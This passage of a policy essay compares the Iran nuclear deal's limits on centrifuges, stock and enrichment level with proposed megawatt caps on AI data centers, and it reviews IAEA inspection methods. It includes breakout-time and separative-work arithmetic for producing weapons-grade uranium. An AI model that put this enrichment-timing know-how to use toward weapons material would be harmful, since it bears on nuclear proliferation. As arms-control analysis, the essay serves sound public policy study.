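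If each centrifuge did only 0.9 SWU per year, the breakout time would rise to 11.7 months. Operators would also need time to rearrange the cascades, so "about a year" is a fair summary. With 0.4% tails, however, the minimum falls to about nine and a half months. Mistaking the 300 kg of gas for 300 kg of uranium would lower the estimate by a similar amount.

The same method gave a minimum of about six weeks for the 9,000 machines Iran had working before the deal. This agrees with an October 2015 estimate of less than two months by the Wisconsin Project, which runs the Iran Watch website.

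Each limit depended on the others. The next table removes each of the three limits in turn. King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) estimates that all of Iran's installed centrifuges could together supply about 24,000 SWU per year, and the table uses that figure for the case without a machine limit.

| Case | Capacity per year | Work for one significant quantity | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
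| All three limits | 5,060 SWU | 4,450 SWU | 10.6 months |
| No limit on machines | 24,000 SWU | 4,450 SWU | 2.2 months |
| No limit on stock | 5,060 SWU | 1,900 SWU | 4.5 months |
| No limit on enrichment level | 5,060 SWU | 515 SWU | 1.2 months |

Without the stock limit, Iran could have kept accumulating 3.67% uranium until it had enough feed for a bomb. The 4.5-month estimate assumes that the tails, the uranium left over from enrichment, contain 0.3% uranium-235. With a large stock, Iran could leave more uranium-235 in the tails, and at 1.5% the time drops to 2.6 months.

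Removing the limit on enrichment level would shorten breakout time the most, even if the stock stayed at 300 kg of gas. Iran could then have openly filled that allowance with 20% enriched uranium, which its 5,060 centrifuges could have produced in about a year and a half. Reaching 20% takes about 90% of the separative work needed for weapons-grade uranium. Because that work would have been legal, breakout time would start only after it was done, leaving just over five weeks.

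Any one of these limits alone would have left Iran about five weeks or less from a bomb's worth of material. A much lower limit on machines could have lengthened that time. In 2014 the six powers were demanding a reduction to about 1,500 IR-1s, according to the Arms Control Association. With 1.5% tails and unlimited 3.67% uranium, 1,500 machines would take about nine months to produce enough material for a bomb. By shrinking the stock to 300 kg, the negotiators could allow Iran more than three times as many machines and still get a slightly longer breakout time. Defense One (2020) also describes how negotiators can hold breakout time steady by tightening one limit while loosening another.

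### The dispute over the estimate

American negotiators had instructions to push breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One. The Obama administration said the agreement achieved this. In January 2019, when the United States had left the agreement but Iran was still observing it, the US intelligence community judged that the deal had extended breakout time "from a few months to about one year".

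Albright, one of the best-known critics of the estimate, agreed with the basic calculation. He told the Senate in August 2015 that his group's average estimate under the limits was 12 to 14 months, with a minimum of 11 to 12. His objection was about the centrifuges in storage. If Iran decided to build a bomb, it would presumably bring them back, starting with the IR-2m, its most advanced deployed model.

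Albright assumed that Iran could reinstall two cascades a month and that each IR-2m would do about 4 SWU per year, which reduced breakout time to six or seven months. If Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, it was nine or ten months, which he did not consider a significant change given the uncertainties. Strategic Simplicity also assumes two restored IR-1 cascades a month and gives a similar estimate of nine months. Adding six IR-2m cascades to the calculation above, followed by IR-1s, gives about six and a half months, so Albright's lower figure follows from his assumptions.

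Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, had told the same committee that Iran would need two to three years to reinstall all its equipment. Albright calculated that this meant reinstalling two to three cascades a month, at least as fast as he had assumed. The order of reinstallation matters more than the total time, because all six IR-2m cascades could be back in place within three months, long before the rest.

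It is harder to judge whether the stored IR-2m machines would work. Iran had operated only one IR-2m cascade, in the pilot plant next to the main plant, and Albright conceded that his assumptions were very difficult to verify. He wanted the United States to have the stored machines dismantled in a way that made them hard to use again, which would have removed most of the disagreement.

The Belfer guide accepts the estimate of about one year and states its assumptions. The estimate is based on the observed output of the IR-1 and on cascades that Iran had not arranged for making highly enriched uranium. Some outside experts thought that better performance, rearranged cascades, extra stock and reinstalled machines could shorten the time by a few months or more. The guide notes that Iran had never produced weapons-grade uranium and could not be sure of avoiding technical problems.

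In *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020), Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson argue that breakout estimates can make the danger look too immediate. Breakout time ends when a state has enough enriched gas for a bomb, but the state must still turn the gas into metal, build the explosive device and fit it to a missile. Former American officials thought these steps would take about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put the whole path to a bomb at about two years. Davenport and Masterson also doubt that any government would risk a war for one untested weapon.

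These points are sound, but they do not make the breakout estimate less useful. Davenport and Masterson acknowledge that the later steps happen in small workshops that are easier to hide, so producing the material is the last stage that outsiders can time with any confidence. Even the six or seven months in Albright's worse case would have been useful. JINSA (2022), a report from a think tank critical of the deal, warns that with less than two months, the United States and its partners might struggle to detect a dash for a bomb and respond in time.

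### Enough for a bomb, too little for a power station

Khamenei's figure of 190,000 SWU came from the annual fuel needs of Iran's only nuclear power station, the 1,000 MW plant at Bushehr. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Practical Nuclear Needs* summarizes a report by the Iranian outlet NuclearEnergy.ir, which put those needs at 190,738 SWU. King's College London, citing the analyst Mark Hibbs, put them at about 100,000. Even at the lower figure, fuelling Bushehr for one year takes as much separative work as producing about 18 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, or about 35 at the Iranian figure.

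The 5,060 centrifuges would have needed about 20 years to enrich one year's fuel for Bushehr at the lower estimate of its needs, and 38 years at the Iranian estimate. A plant with a capacity of 100,000 SWU per year could produce a significant quantity from natural uranium in about 20 days, or in about four days if it started from a stock of its own 3.67% product, with 1.5% tails. No capacity figure could have satisfied both sides, because a plant large enough to fuel Bushehr would have reduced breakout time to days or weeks.

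The limits left Iran enough enrichment capacity, measured in SWU, for research reactors. NuclearEnergy.ir put the annual needs of the Tehran Research Reactor at 830 SWU, and King's College London gave 1,170 to 2,340 SWU for the planned Arak reactor, depending on its final design. But the Tehran reactor uses fuel enriched to nearly 20%, far above the permitted level, so the agreement had Iran obtain that fuel, or the uranium for it, from abroad. If Iran made the fuel itself, the uranium would arrive in lots of about 5 kg, each released only after the IAEA had confirmed the use of the previous one.

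Iran had reasons to distrust foreign suppliers. It owned 10% of Eurodif, a European enrichment company, but never received the share of the output it expected, and in 2009 it failed to obtain fuel for the Tehran reactor. Its case for 190,000 SWU of enrichment capacity was weaker. King's College London said the number was too high for Bushehr alone and far too low for the 20 reactors some Iranian officials talked about, and suspected it was an opening bid. Russia was supplying Bushehr under a contract due to run until 2021. According to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Talks Alert, July 7*, Russia had to keep supplying the plant after that unless Iran chose not to renew.

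The agreement limited Iran's enrichment capacity to a level that made sense for a country buying its reactor fuel elsewhere. A cap on data centers could similarly restrict ordinary use. If serving a popular model to customers takes more computing than training a dangerous one, a cap low enough to delay the training would restrict the service first.

### What Iran could do after year 10

The Arms Control Association's *Two-Stage Proposal for Limiting Iran's Uranium Enrichment Program* describes a plan that four Princeton researchers, including a former Iranian negotiator and a former White House official, had proposed to postpone the conflict. It would allow Iran a small enrichment capacity for research reactors at first and potentially enough for power reactors later. The JCPOA also allowed growth over time, under a long-term enrichment plan that Iran submitted to the IAEA and that the parties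 kept secret.

The Associated Press obtained the plan in July 2016, and the Institute for Science and International Security published most of its wording the following month. In years 11 to 13, Iran would replace its IR-1s with between 2,500 and 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges. The number allowed fell as the measured output of each machine rose, from 3,500 at 3.6 SWU per year or less to 2,500 at 5 SWU per year or more. Iran and the IAEA would adjust the number every eight months if the measured output changed.

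Where the agreement allowed better centrifuges, it replaced the limit on the number of one model with something close to a limit on SWU. At both ends of the range, the number of machines multiplied by the output of each is about 12,500 SWU per year. But the formula never lowered the number of machines below 2,500, so centrifuges that each did 6 SWU per year would have given Iran 15,000.

The Institute added one test cascade each of IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges to its estimate and calculated a capacity of 14,567 SWU per year by the end of year 13, about three times that of the first decade. It divided the one-year breakout time by three to get four months. The formula gives a similar answer, 3.7 months, because the stock and enrichment limits would still have applied.

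The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* says that the limits in years 11 to 13 would ensure that Iran's overall capacity "remains the same", and the association's 2021 fact sheet repeats the claim. The claim appears to be wrong, because the plan, as the Institute quotes it, commits Iran to "expand installed enrichment capacity" at a roughly steady rate. The Institute did not release the document, but says that an official who had seen it confirmed the wording.

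After year 13 the plan did not limit the number of IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges, and Iran intended to reach 100,000 SWU per year soon afterwards. The stock and enrichment limits would have lapsed after year 15. Estimates in the Belfer guide of the breakout time at that point ranged from a few weeks to two to three months, which was roughly the breakout time before the deal. Albright thought it could fall to days within a few more years.

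### How the agreement ended

The limits took effect on January 16, 2016. The ten-year limits would have expired in January 2026 and the 15-year limits in January 2031, but the agreement broke down before either date.

- **May 2018:** The United States withdrew and reimposed its sanctions.
- **May 8, 2019:** Iran announced that it would stop observing some of the limits, with further steps every 60 days unless the remaining parties made up for the American sanctions, according to JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019).
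- **July 2019:** Iran exceeded the stock limit on July 1 and the 3.67% enrichment limit later that month.
- **January 5, 2020:** Iran announced that it would no longer observe the limit on the number of installed centrifuges, as Hickey (2020), in *Five things to know about Iran's nuclear announcement*, reports.
- **June 2025:** Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites.
- **September 2025:** The United Nations sanctions that the agreement had lifted came back into force.
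- **October 18, 2025:** The agreement ended, according to the encyclopedia entry *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, which also dates Iran's withdrawal to 2025.
- **February 2026:** A new war with Iran began.

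## What a megawatt limit on data centers would bound

The JCPOA limited a named model of centrifuge whose output inspectors could measure. A megawatt limit on data centers would instead limit their electricity use. The amount of AI training it allowed would depend on how much of that electricity reached the chips, how fast the chips were, how fully developers used them and how long training ran.

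### From megawatts to FLOP

The total computing in a training run is

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × time

The number of chips is the facility's power divided by the power each installed chip needs, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment.

Epoch AI, a research institute, gives formulas of this kind in its *Methodology* and uses them to estimate the computing capacity of data centers that it studies through satellite images, permits and company statements. The example below applies them to a 100-day run at a 100 MW site filled with H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

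1. Cooling and other overheads take part of the 100 MW. Epoch AI assumes that at peak, a site run by a large cloud company such as Google or Amazon draws 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment, and that other sites draw 1.4 times as much. At 1.2, the computing equipment gets 83 MW. This is the site's IT power.
2. An H100 draws 700 W, according to Scher and colleagues. The server around it needs power for processors, memory and networking, and the site has other computing hardware. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover these extras when it has no specific figures. Each H100 then takes about 1.22 kW of IT power, or 1.46 kW of facility power, so the site can hold about 68,400 of them.
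3. Each H100 can perform at most 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Together they have a peak speed of 6.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second.
4. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If they achieve 35% of peak, the site performs 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second.
5. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, which gives about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

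Several of these inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI derived the factor of 1.74 from a newer Nvidia server, and H100 servers probably need somewhat more power per chip. The 35% is an assumption, and Scher and colleagues instead use 50%, which they call "realistic but optimistic".

The format of the numbers makes a bigger difference. A chip can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. As far as Epoch AI knows, most of the largest training runs use 8 bits, so the same site would perform about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. A rule that limits FLOP therefore has to specify how to count them. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty counts the operations a run performs or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

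Newer chips raise the total again. Data centers began installing Nvidia's B200 in large numbers in 2025. According to Nvidia's specifications for its large server racks, each B200 performs about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second and draws 1.2 kW. With the same overheads as before, each needs about 2.5 kW of facility power. The 100 MW site can power only 39,900 of them, but together they perform about one and a half times as many operations per second as the H100s.

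The last column of the table gives the time each version of the site would take to perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for the largest training runs known in late 2025.

| Contents of a 100 MW site | FLOP in 100 days | Time for 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 35% of peak | 2.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 244 days |
| H100, 8-bit, 35% of peak, less efficient cooling (1.4) | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 142 days |
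| H100, 8-bit, 35% of peak | 4.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 122 days |
| H100, 8-bit, 50% of peak | 5.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 85 days |
| B200, 8-bit, 35% of peak | 6.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 83 days |

A B200 site that reached 50% of peak would perform 8.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, more than four times the figure in the first row. Inspectors who knew only that a site drew 100 MW could not tell which of these cases applied.

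### How low a ceiling would have to be

A 100 MW cap on each site would not prevent a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would take about four months on H100s and less than three on B200s. The cap would hardly slow smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. The H100 site, using 8-bit numbers and running at 35% of peak performance, could repeat that run in about 18 hours. It would pass the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in two and a half days and the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order in 24 days.

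Negotiators of the JCPOA wanted a breakout time of one year. The next table shows the highest power cap at which training runs of various sizes would take at least that long, assuming 8-bit numbers and 35% of peak performance.

| Size of run | Cap with H100s | Cap with B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 67 kW | 45 kW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 0.67 MW | 0.45 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 6.7 MW | 4.5 MW |
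| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 33 MW | 23 MW |

The cap in the last row is about the power draw of an ordinary commercial data center, and the cap in the first row is closer to that of a supermarket. All these figures assume that the developer devotes one whole site to a single run and does not split the run across sites.

A cap would also leave developers free to train for longer than a year. It limits how fast a site can compute, so it limits the size of a run only if something else limits the run's length. Competition discourages long runs today, because a rival may release a better model before the run ends. If an international cap slowed every rival equally, that pressure would weaken, and developers might well accept runs of two or three years.

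### The size of today's data centers

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site Amazon operates for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first as of November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company and led the ranking in September, has about 946 MW. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

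If Colossus 2 contained only H100s and used all of them on one run, it could perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 11 days. This is a rough upper bound on its speed with that chip, because companies often divide a site among several jobs or customers. Epoch AI's figures are estimates of capacity, and a site may draw less. Epoch reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

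Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. Colossus 1 passed it the next month with the equivalent of 100,000 and had 200,000 by February 2025. New Carlisle reached 300,000 that June. A 100 MW cap on each site would allow about 68,000 H100s, or enough B200s to match about 100,000 H100s. This would return the largest sites to roughly their size in late summer 2024.

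Data centers planned for the next two years are much larger than today's. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, and New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW the same year. Even a limit of 1,000 MW per site would therefore interfere with several projects under construction, but a site at that limit could still repeat the largest training runs of 2025 in less than two weeks.

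A treaty would have to define "megawatts." Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, which excludes cooling, whereas a utility usually sees the load of the whole facility. The choice can change which site is larger. New Carlisle ranks above Colossus 2 by IT power, but if Epoch AI's default ratios held for both, Colossus 2 would need more facility power, at about 1,320 MW compared with about 1,240 MW. The limit could apply to a site's design capacity, its highest actual load or its average load over a year. It would also need to cover electricity that a site generates itself, because some data centers run on their own gas turbines while they wait for a grid connection. Highest actual facility load, from all sources, is probably the easiest of these to check. Limiting it would also give operators a reason to improve their cooling, since lowering the ratio of facility power to IT power from 1.4 to 1.2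 frees enough power for 17% more chips.

The parties would also need to define a site. Epoch AI groups buildings that have the same owner or operator and stand less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. Scher and colleagues consider both location and network, and count separate machines as one cluster if the links between them are fast enough or if they work on the same task. Under a limit of 100 MW per site, a company could build a dozen sites with about as much total power as New Carlisle. Whether it could train one model across those sites would depend mostly on the network links between them, which power readings do not measure.

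A limit on a company's or a country's total power would avoid that problem, but it would require a complete list of sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 MW are harder for it to find, and it expects they could add up to a significant share.

### Training and serving under one ceiling

A limit on total power would cover both training and serving customers. If about two-thirds of AI computing goes to inference, by Heffernan's rough figure, a company with 1,000 MW would use about 670 MW to run its models and 330 MW to train new ones and do research.

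Suppose regulators cut this company to 500 MW. It could keep all 330 MW for training and research and reduce its service to customers by three-quarters. If it gave up nearly everything except a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, that run would take more than 100 days on B200s only if the limit fell below about 83 MW, a cut of more than 90%. In practice, the company needs revenue from customers to pay for its chips, and its researchers need computing for experiments, so training would slow well before that point, and the company would decide by how much.

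Enrichment has a similar difficulty, since a power reactor's fuel takes far more separative work than a bomb. In AI, however, the line between civil and dangerous use is less clear. If the main danger comes from training a new model, serving customers is harmless and a power cap restricts it for no benefit. If the danger comes from running thousands of copies of a model that can do AI research or cause harm in other ways, governments would want to limit inference too.

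Scher and colleagues' draft focuses on preventing training, but they acknowledge that once developers have trained a model able to cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. A power cap limits both training and inference from the start, without anyone having to inspect the work. This seems to be the best argument for setting the limit in megawatts, and it grows stronger as AI systems do more of the research themselves.

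AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes the opposite approach of regulating how companies divide their computing. The group, which forecasts AI progress, suggests that the US government could require AI companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. A simpler version would require 100% for customers, which would amount to a pause in training.

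For the company with 1,000 MW, a 5% share is 50 MW. If the company used all of that for one run on B200s, it could complete 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about five and a half months. Customers would still have 700 MW. A 50 MW cap on the whole company would slow that run no more than the 5% share does, but it would leave almost nothing for customers.

The allocation rule therefore costs much less for the same delay, but it is harder to enforce. The AI Futures Project wants auditors with extensive access inside the companies to check that computing reported as customer service really is that. Companies would also have to agree not to train on their customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since either would let work done for customers feed the next model. An electricity meter would be enough to enforce a power cap at a known site, at least if the parties had agreed on what to measure.

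### Who has proposed limiting power

Proposals to cap AI by its power use are rare, and the clearest is a blog post. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* recommends that the United States and China negotiate a limit on how many gigawatts of new data centers each may build. The argument is that AI systems that improve themselves will need far more computing capacity, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. Other countries could join and might be allowed to build more, to serve their own populations.

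The post models its verification plan on nuclear inspections. Governments would declare data centers of a gigawatt or more, as they declare nuclear sites to the IAEA. Inspectors would visit the data centers and keep accounts of processors and memory, as the IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material. The proposal thus relies on counting chips even though the limit is in gigawatts.

The post gives no figure for the limit and does not specify whether sites already under construction would count as additional. This matters because New Carlisle alone is due to grow by almost 900 MW. The gigawatt threshold for declaration is also high. A government would not have to declare a 900 MW site full of B200s, which could perform 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about nine days. The idea is a reasonable way to slow the growth of total capacity, but it would do little to restrict a single training run of the size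 developers have already completed.

Two U.S. bills use megawatts to decide which data centers they cover. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* sets a 20 MW threshold, enough power for about 13,700 H100s, but would also cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale," whatever its power. The bill would also require the Energy Department to report every quarter on each AI data center's energy use, and would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws. The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026 would require disclosures from sites that demand 25 MW or more, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding.

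Local governments may limit power for reasons that have little to do with AI's capabilities. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), written for opponents of data center expansion, lists limits on energy use alongside rules on noise, water and air pollution. A town that refused a large grid connection on these grounds would restrict AI computing as a side effect, but the developer could build elsewhere.

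### What treaty drafts count instead

Most detailed proposals for international agreements would set limits on operations or chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because people could otherwise take a published model and improve it.

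The upper threshold is below the size of runs that several developers had completed by 2025. Scher and colleagues set it that low partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, while the number of operations in a training run is relatively easy to define and measure.

To make the first limit enforceable, a second would require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. At 50% of peak, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so the prohibited runs would be impractical on unmonitored chips alone. Sixteen H100s need about 23 kW of facility power and cost about $500,000 in 2025. An equivalent power cap would have to apply to loads as small as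 those of a few dozen homes, and regulators could not use it to tell a small AI cluster from a workshop or a restaurant. The draft treats electricity use as one of many clues to where large groups of chips are.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that is also based on operations. It reports that regulatory proposals often suggest thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a training run and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for a group of chips. In 8-bit operations, the second threshold corresponds to about 74 MW of facility power with H100s and about 50 MW with B200s, the next generation. A megawatt cap set to match the threshold for H100s would therefore let a facility with B200s exceed it by about 50%.

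Al Ramiah and colleagues also considered measuring memory speed and the speed of connections between chips, both of which affect how much of its peak performance a site can achieve. They judged these too complex and variable to be the main trigger, though useful for secondary checks. The same would apply to the share of peak performance in the power calculation, which a treaty could not fix in advance.

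Other proposals count chips or inspect the work itself:

- *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes inspections of chip factories, which could check that a factory made no more than a maximum number of chips or made only authorized designs.
- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who would count the chips in declared data centers and install cameras to make sure that none left.
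- AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would have inspectors work beside the staff of laboratories and data centers, so that they could notice an unapproved training run.
- Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a plan under which data centers would eventually run software that let either China or the United States halt their work. Sites that trained models would publish basic facts such as the size of their runs.

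An American export rule of January 2025 capped the amount of advanced AI chips that each country in a middle group, neither close allies nor adversaries, could import between 2025 and 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, which would need about 73 MW. Countries that aligned their chip controls with the American ones could get up to twice as much, and approved American cloud companies could build data centers in middle-group countries without using any of the host country's limit.

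The rule measured chips by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about the same on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, which it processes twice as fast, so the measure avoids the factor of two in the power calculation. A B200 scores about two and a half times as high as an H100, so each one would have used up that much more of the allowance. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, so nobody learned how well the cap would have worked.

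## Counting capacity, output and stock

A megawatt cap would limit only how fast a data center can work, whereas the JCPOA combined several kinds of limit. Checking compliance with those limits requires distinguishing capacity, output and stock. A plant's capacity is the separative work its centrifuges could do in a year. Its output is the enriched uranium it produced over some period, which analysts can convert into separative work. A country's stock is the enriched uranium it holds on a given day.

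A country's stock of enriched uranium can fall while its plants keep producing more, as happened in Iran in 2014. In September, Iran held 7,765 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched up to 5%. The IAEA reported that the stock had fallen because Iran had begun turning some of the gas into oxide. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2014) reproduces an IAEA report from early November that gives the stock as 8,290 kg. By November 24 it was down to 7,395 kg, according to the IAEA (2014), although Iran's three enrichment plants had produced 2,566 kg since January 20. Anyone who tracked only the stock could have mistaken the November drop for a halt in production.

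### Inspection without a ceiling

IAEA inspectors check all three quantities, but ordinary inspections do not limit any of them. Article III.A.5 of the agency's statute authorizes safeguards to ensure that nuclear material and equipment under its supervision are not used for military purposes (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Most states with safeguards have a comprehensive agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. Under these agreements, inspectors look for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country (IAEA, *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, 2019).

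A state with such an agreement can build as many centrifuges as it likes if it declares them and uses them peacefully. Inspectors check that a plant stays below a maximum enrichment level, but the state itself declares that maximum.

Whether an enrichment plant operates as declared is a separate question from whether it is allowed to enrich uranium. In November 2014, the IAEA concluded that Iran's enrichment plants had operated as Iran had declared, but noted in the same report that Iran was enriching uranium contrary to resolutions of the Security Council and the IAEA's own board.

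The numerical limits came from Iran's agreements with other governments, which the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* describes as supplementing its safeguards obligations. The IAEA verified the JCPOA but was not a party to it. A memo by FDD (2019), a Washington think tank, recorded that Iran enriched uranium to 4.5% in 2019. This broke the JCPOA's 3.67% limit, but Iran's safeguards agreement contained no such limit.

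The same division of labor matters for the nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that the Trump administration sent to Congress in September 2026. In *Key Questions to Prevent Enrichment and Verify Compliance*, Logan Mintz and Matthew Sharp (2026) object that the agreement neither prohibits Saudi enrichment outright nor requires the IAEA's strongest inspection standard. Safeguards do not prohibit enrichment, so if the two governments want a ban, they will have to write one.

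An AI treaty would need the same two sets of rules, one to establish what each country has and is doing, and one to set limits. Baker's work on verification mostly concerns the first.

### Checking capacity

A state must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build an enrichment plant. Inspectors may visit before the builders pour any concrete. On later visits they walk through the building with detailed plans, looking for pipes, valves or other features that the plans don't show. They may also verify the plant's maximum capacity.

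The IAEA keeps a list of each plant's essential equipment, which for an enrichment plant includes the centrifuges, vacuum pumps and specialized power supplies. From the time this equipment arrives until inspectors confirm that the operator has removed or disabled it, the agency treats the plant as capable of enriching uranium, even if the centrifuges are idle.

The November 2014 report gives three centrifuge counts for Iran's main plant at Natanz. Iran's design information for one of the two production halls provided for about 25,000 centrifuges. Iran had installed 16,428 of them, 15,420 IR-1s and 1,008 IR-2ms. Only 9,156 of the IR-1s and none of the IR-2ms were receiving uranium.

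Inspectors cannot watch the machines all year, so they use seals and cameras to check whether anything has changed since their last visit. The IAEA calls this maintaining continuity of knowledge. The interim deal that preceded the JCPOA froze the number of working cascades at Natanz, and the agency added seals and cameras to confirm that Iran was feeding uranium into no more than 54 cascades.

### Getting inspectors into the cascade halls

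Operators long resisted letting inspectors near the centrifuges, whose design is both a commercial secret and a proliferation risk. In the early 1970s, IAEA experts worked on methods for taking measurements at the plant's perimeter because they expected operators to keep inspectors out of the cascade area. Perimeter measurements can show what enters and leaves the plant, but inspectors who never enter the cascade area cannot see whether the operator has rearranged the pipes.

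In November 1980, six holders of centrifuge technology and the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to settle the matter. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* reports that after about two and a half years they chose "limited-frequency unannounced access", which let inspectors enter the cascade halls a limited number of times without telling the operator in advance. An American contribution, *Selection of potential IAEA inspection strategies involving cascade access*, had compared strategies with different degrees of access, using a planned plant at Portsmouth, Ohio.

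The compromise protected secrets by limiting what inspectors learned. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* describes a go/no-go measurement that the project recommended for use inside the halls. The measurement only had to show whether the gas was enriched to less than 20%, the boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Inspectors also follow agreed routes that let them see the pipes they need to check. Operators may cover sensitive equipment only if restricting access would not protect it well enough.

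The IAEA acknowledges in its guide that this original approach had weaknesses and that some plants could turn low-enriched uranium into highly enriched uranium faster than planners had assumed. The agency added environmental sampling in 1996 and has since developed short-notice random inspections and instruments that measure the gas inside the pipes.

### Checking output

The two mass balances, one for all uranium and one for U-235 alone, also help inspectors detect missing material, if they count what remains in the equipment. The operator weighs and records every cylinder. The IAEA aims to have all the material in these cylinders available for checking and to verify a random sample of at least 20% of it.

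The gap between the records and the uranium physically present is called material unaccounted for. Some gap is normal, because scales and samples are imperfect and a little uranium sticks to pipes. Statisticians check whether measurement error could explain the gap and whether it recurs in the same direction, which might point to a faulty instrument or slow theft.

Inspectors use a system they call a mailbox for unannounced checks of the flow. The operator enters each cylinder in a log that nobody can later alter, often within a day of filling or disconnecting it, and then keeps the cylinder in a set place for a set time. The operator must commit to a figure before knowing which cylinders inspectors will choose, so a false entry risks being caught.

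The online enrichment monitor, which the IAEA installed at Natanz for the JCPOA, measures the enrichment level continuously and in real time on a pipe carrying gas from the cascades. A detector measures the amount of U-235 in the pipe from its gamma rays, while pressure and temperature sensors give the total amount of uranium. Dividing the amount of U-235 by the total gives the enrichment level. The IAEA designed the monitor to go outside the cascade halls, so it does not have to be in a secret place, according to *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*. Shipping samples to Austria and analyzing them, by contrast, could take three weeks or more.

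Inspectors also wipe surfaces in the plant and send the swipes to laboratories, which look for particles enriched above the declared level. The results can take months. When the IAEA reported on Natanz in early November 2014, it had results only for swipes taken up to July 22.

### Checking stock

To check stock, inspectors weigh a cylinder, subtract its empty weight and measure the enrichment and purity of the contents. They can use the operator's scales, which are usually the most accurate, after testing them with weights that the IAEA keeps at the plant under seal. After verifying a cylinder, inspectors can seal it, and on the next visit they need only confirm that the seal is intact. They check the whole inventory once a year, and usually make monthly or unannounced visits in between.

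The IAEA aims to check more dangerous material more often. For highly enriched uranium, it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month. After the strikes of June 2025, it reminded Iran in a letter of July 30 that verification of the country's highly enriched stock was overdue (IAEA 2025). Stock is the easiest of the three quantities to measure while inspectors have access, but measurements soon go out of date once inspectors lose access.

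### Working back from output to capacity

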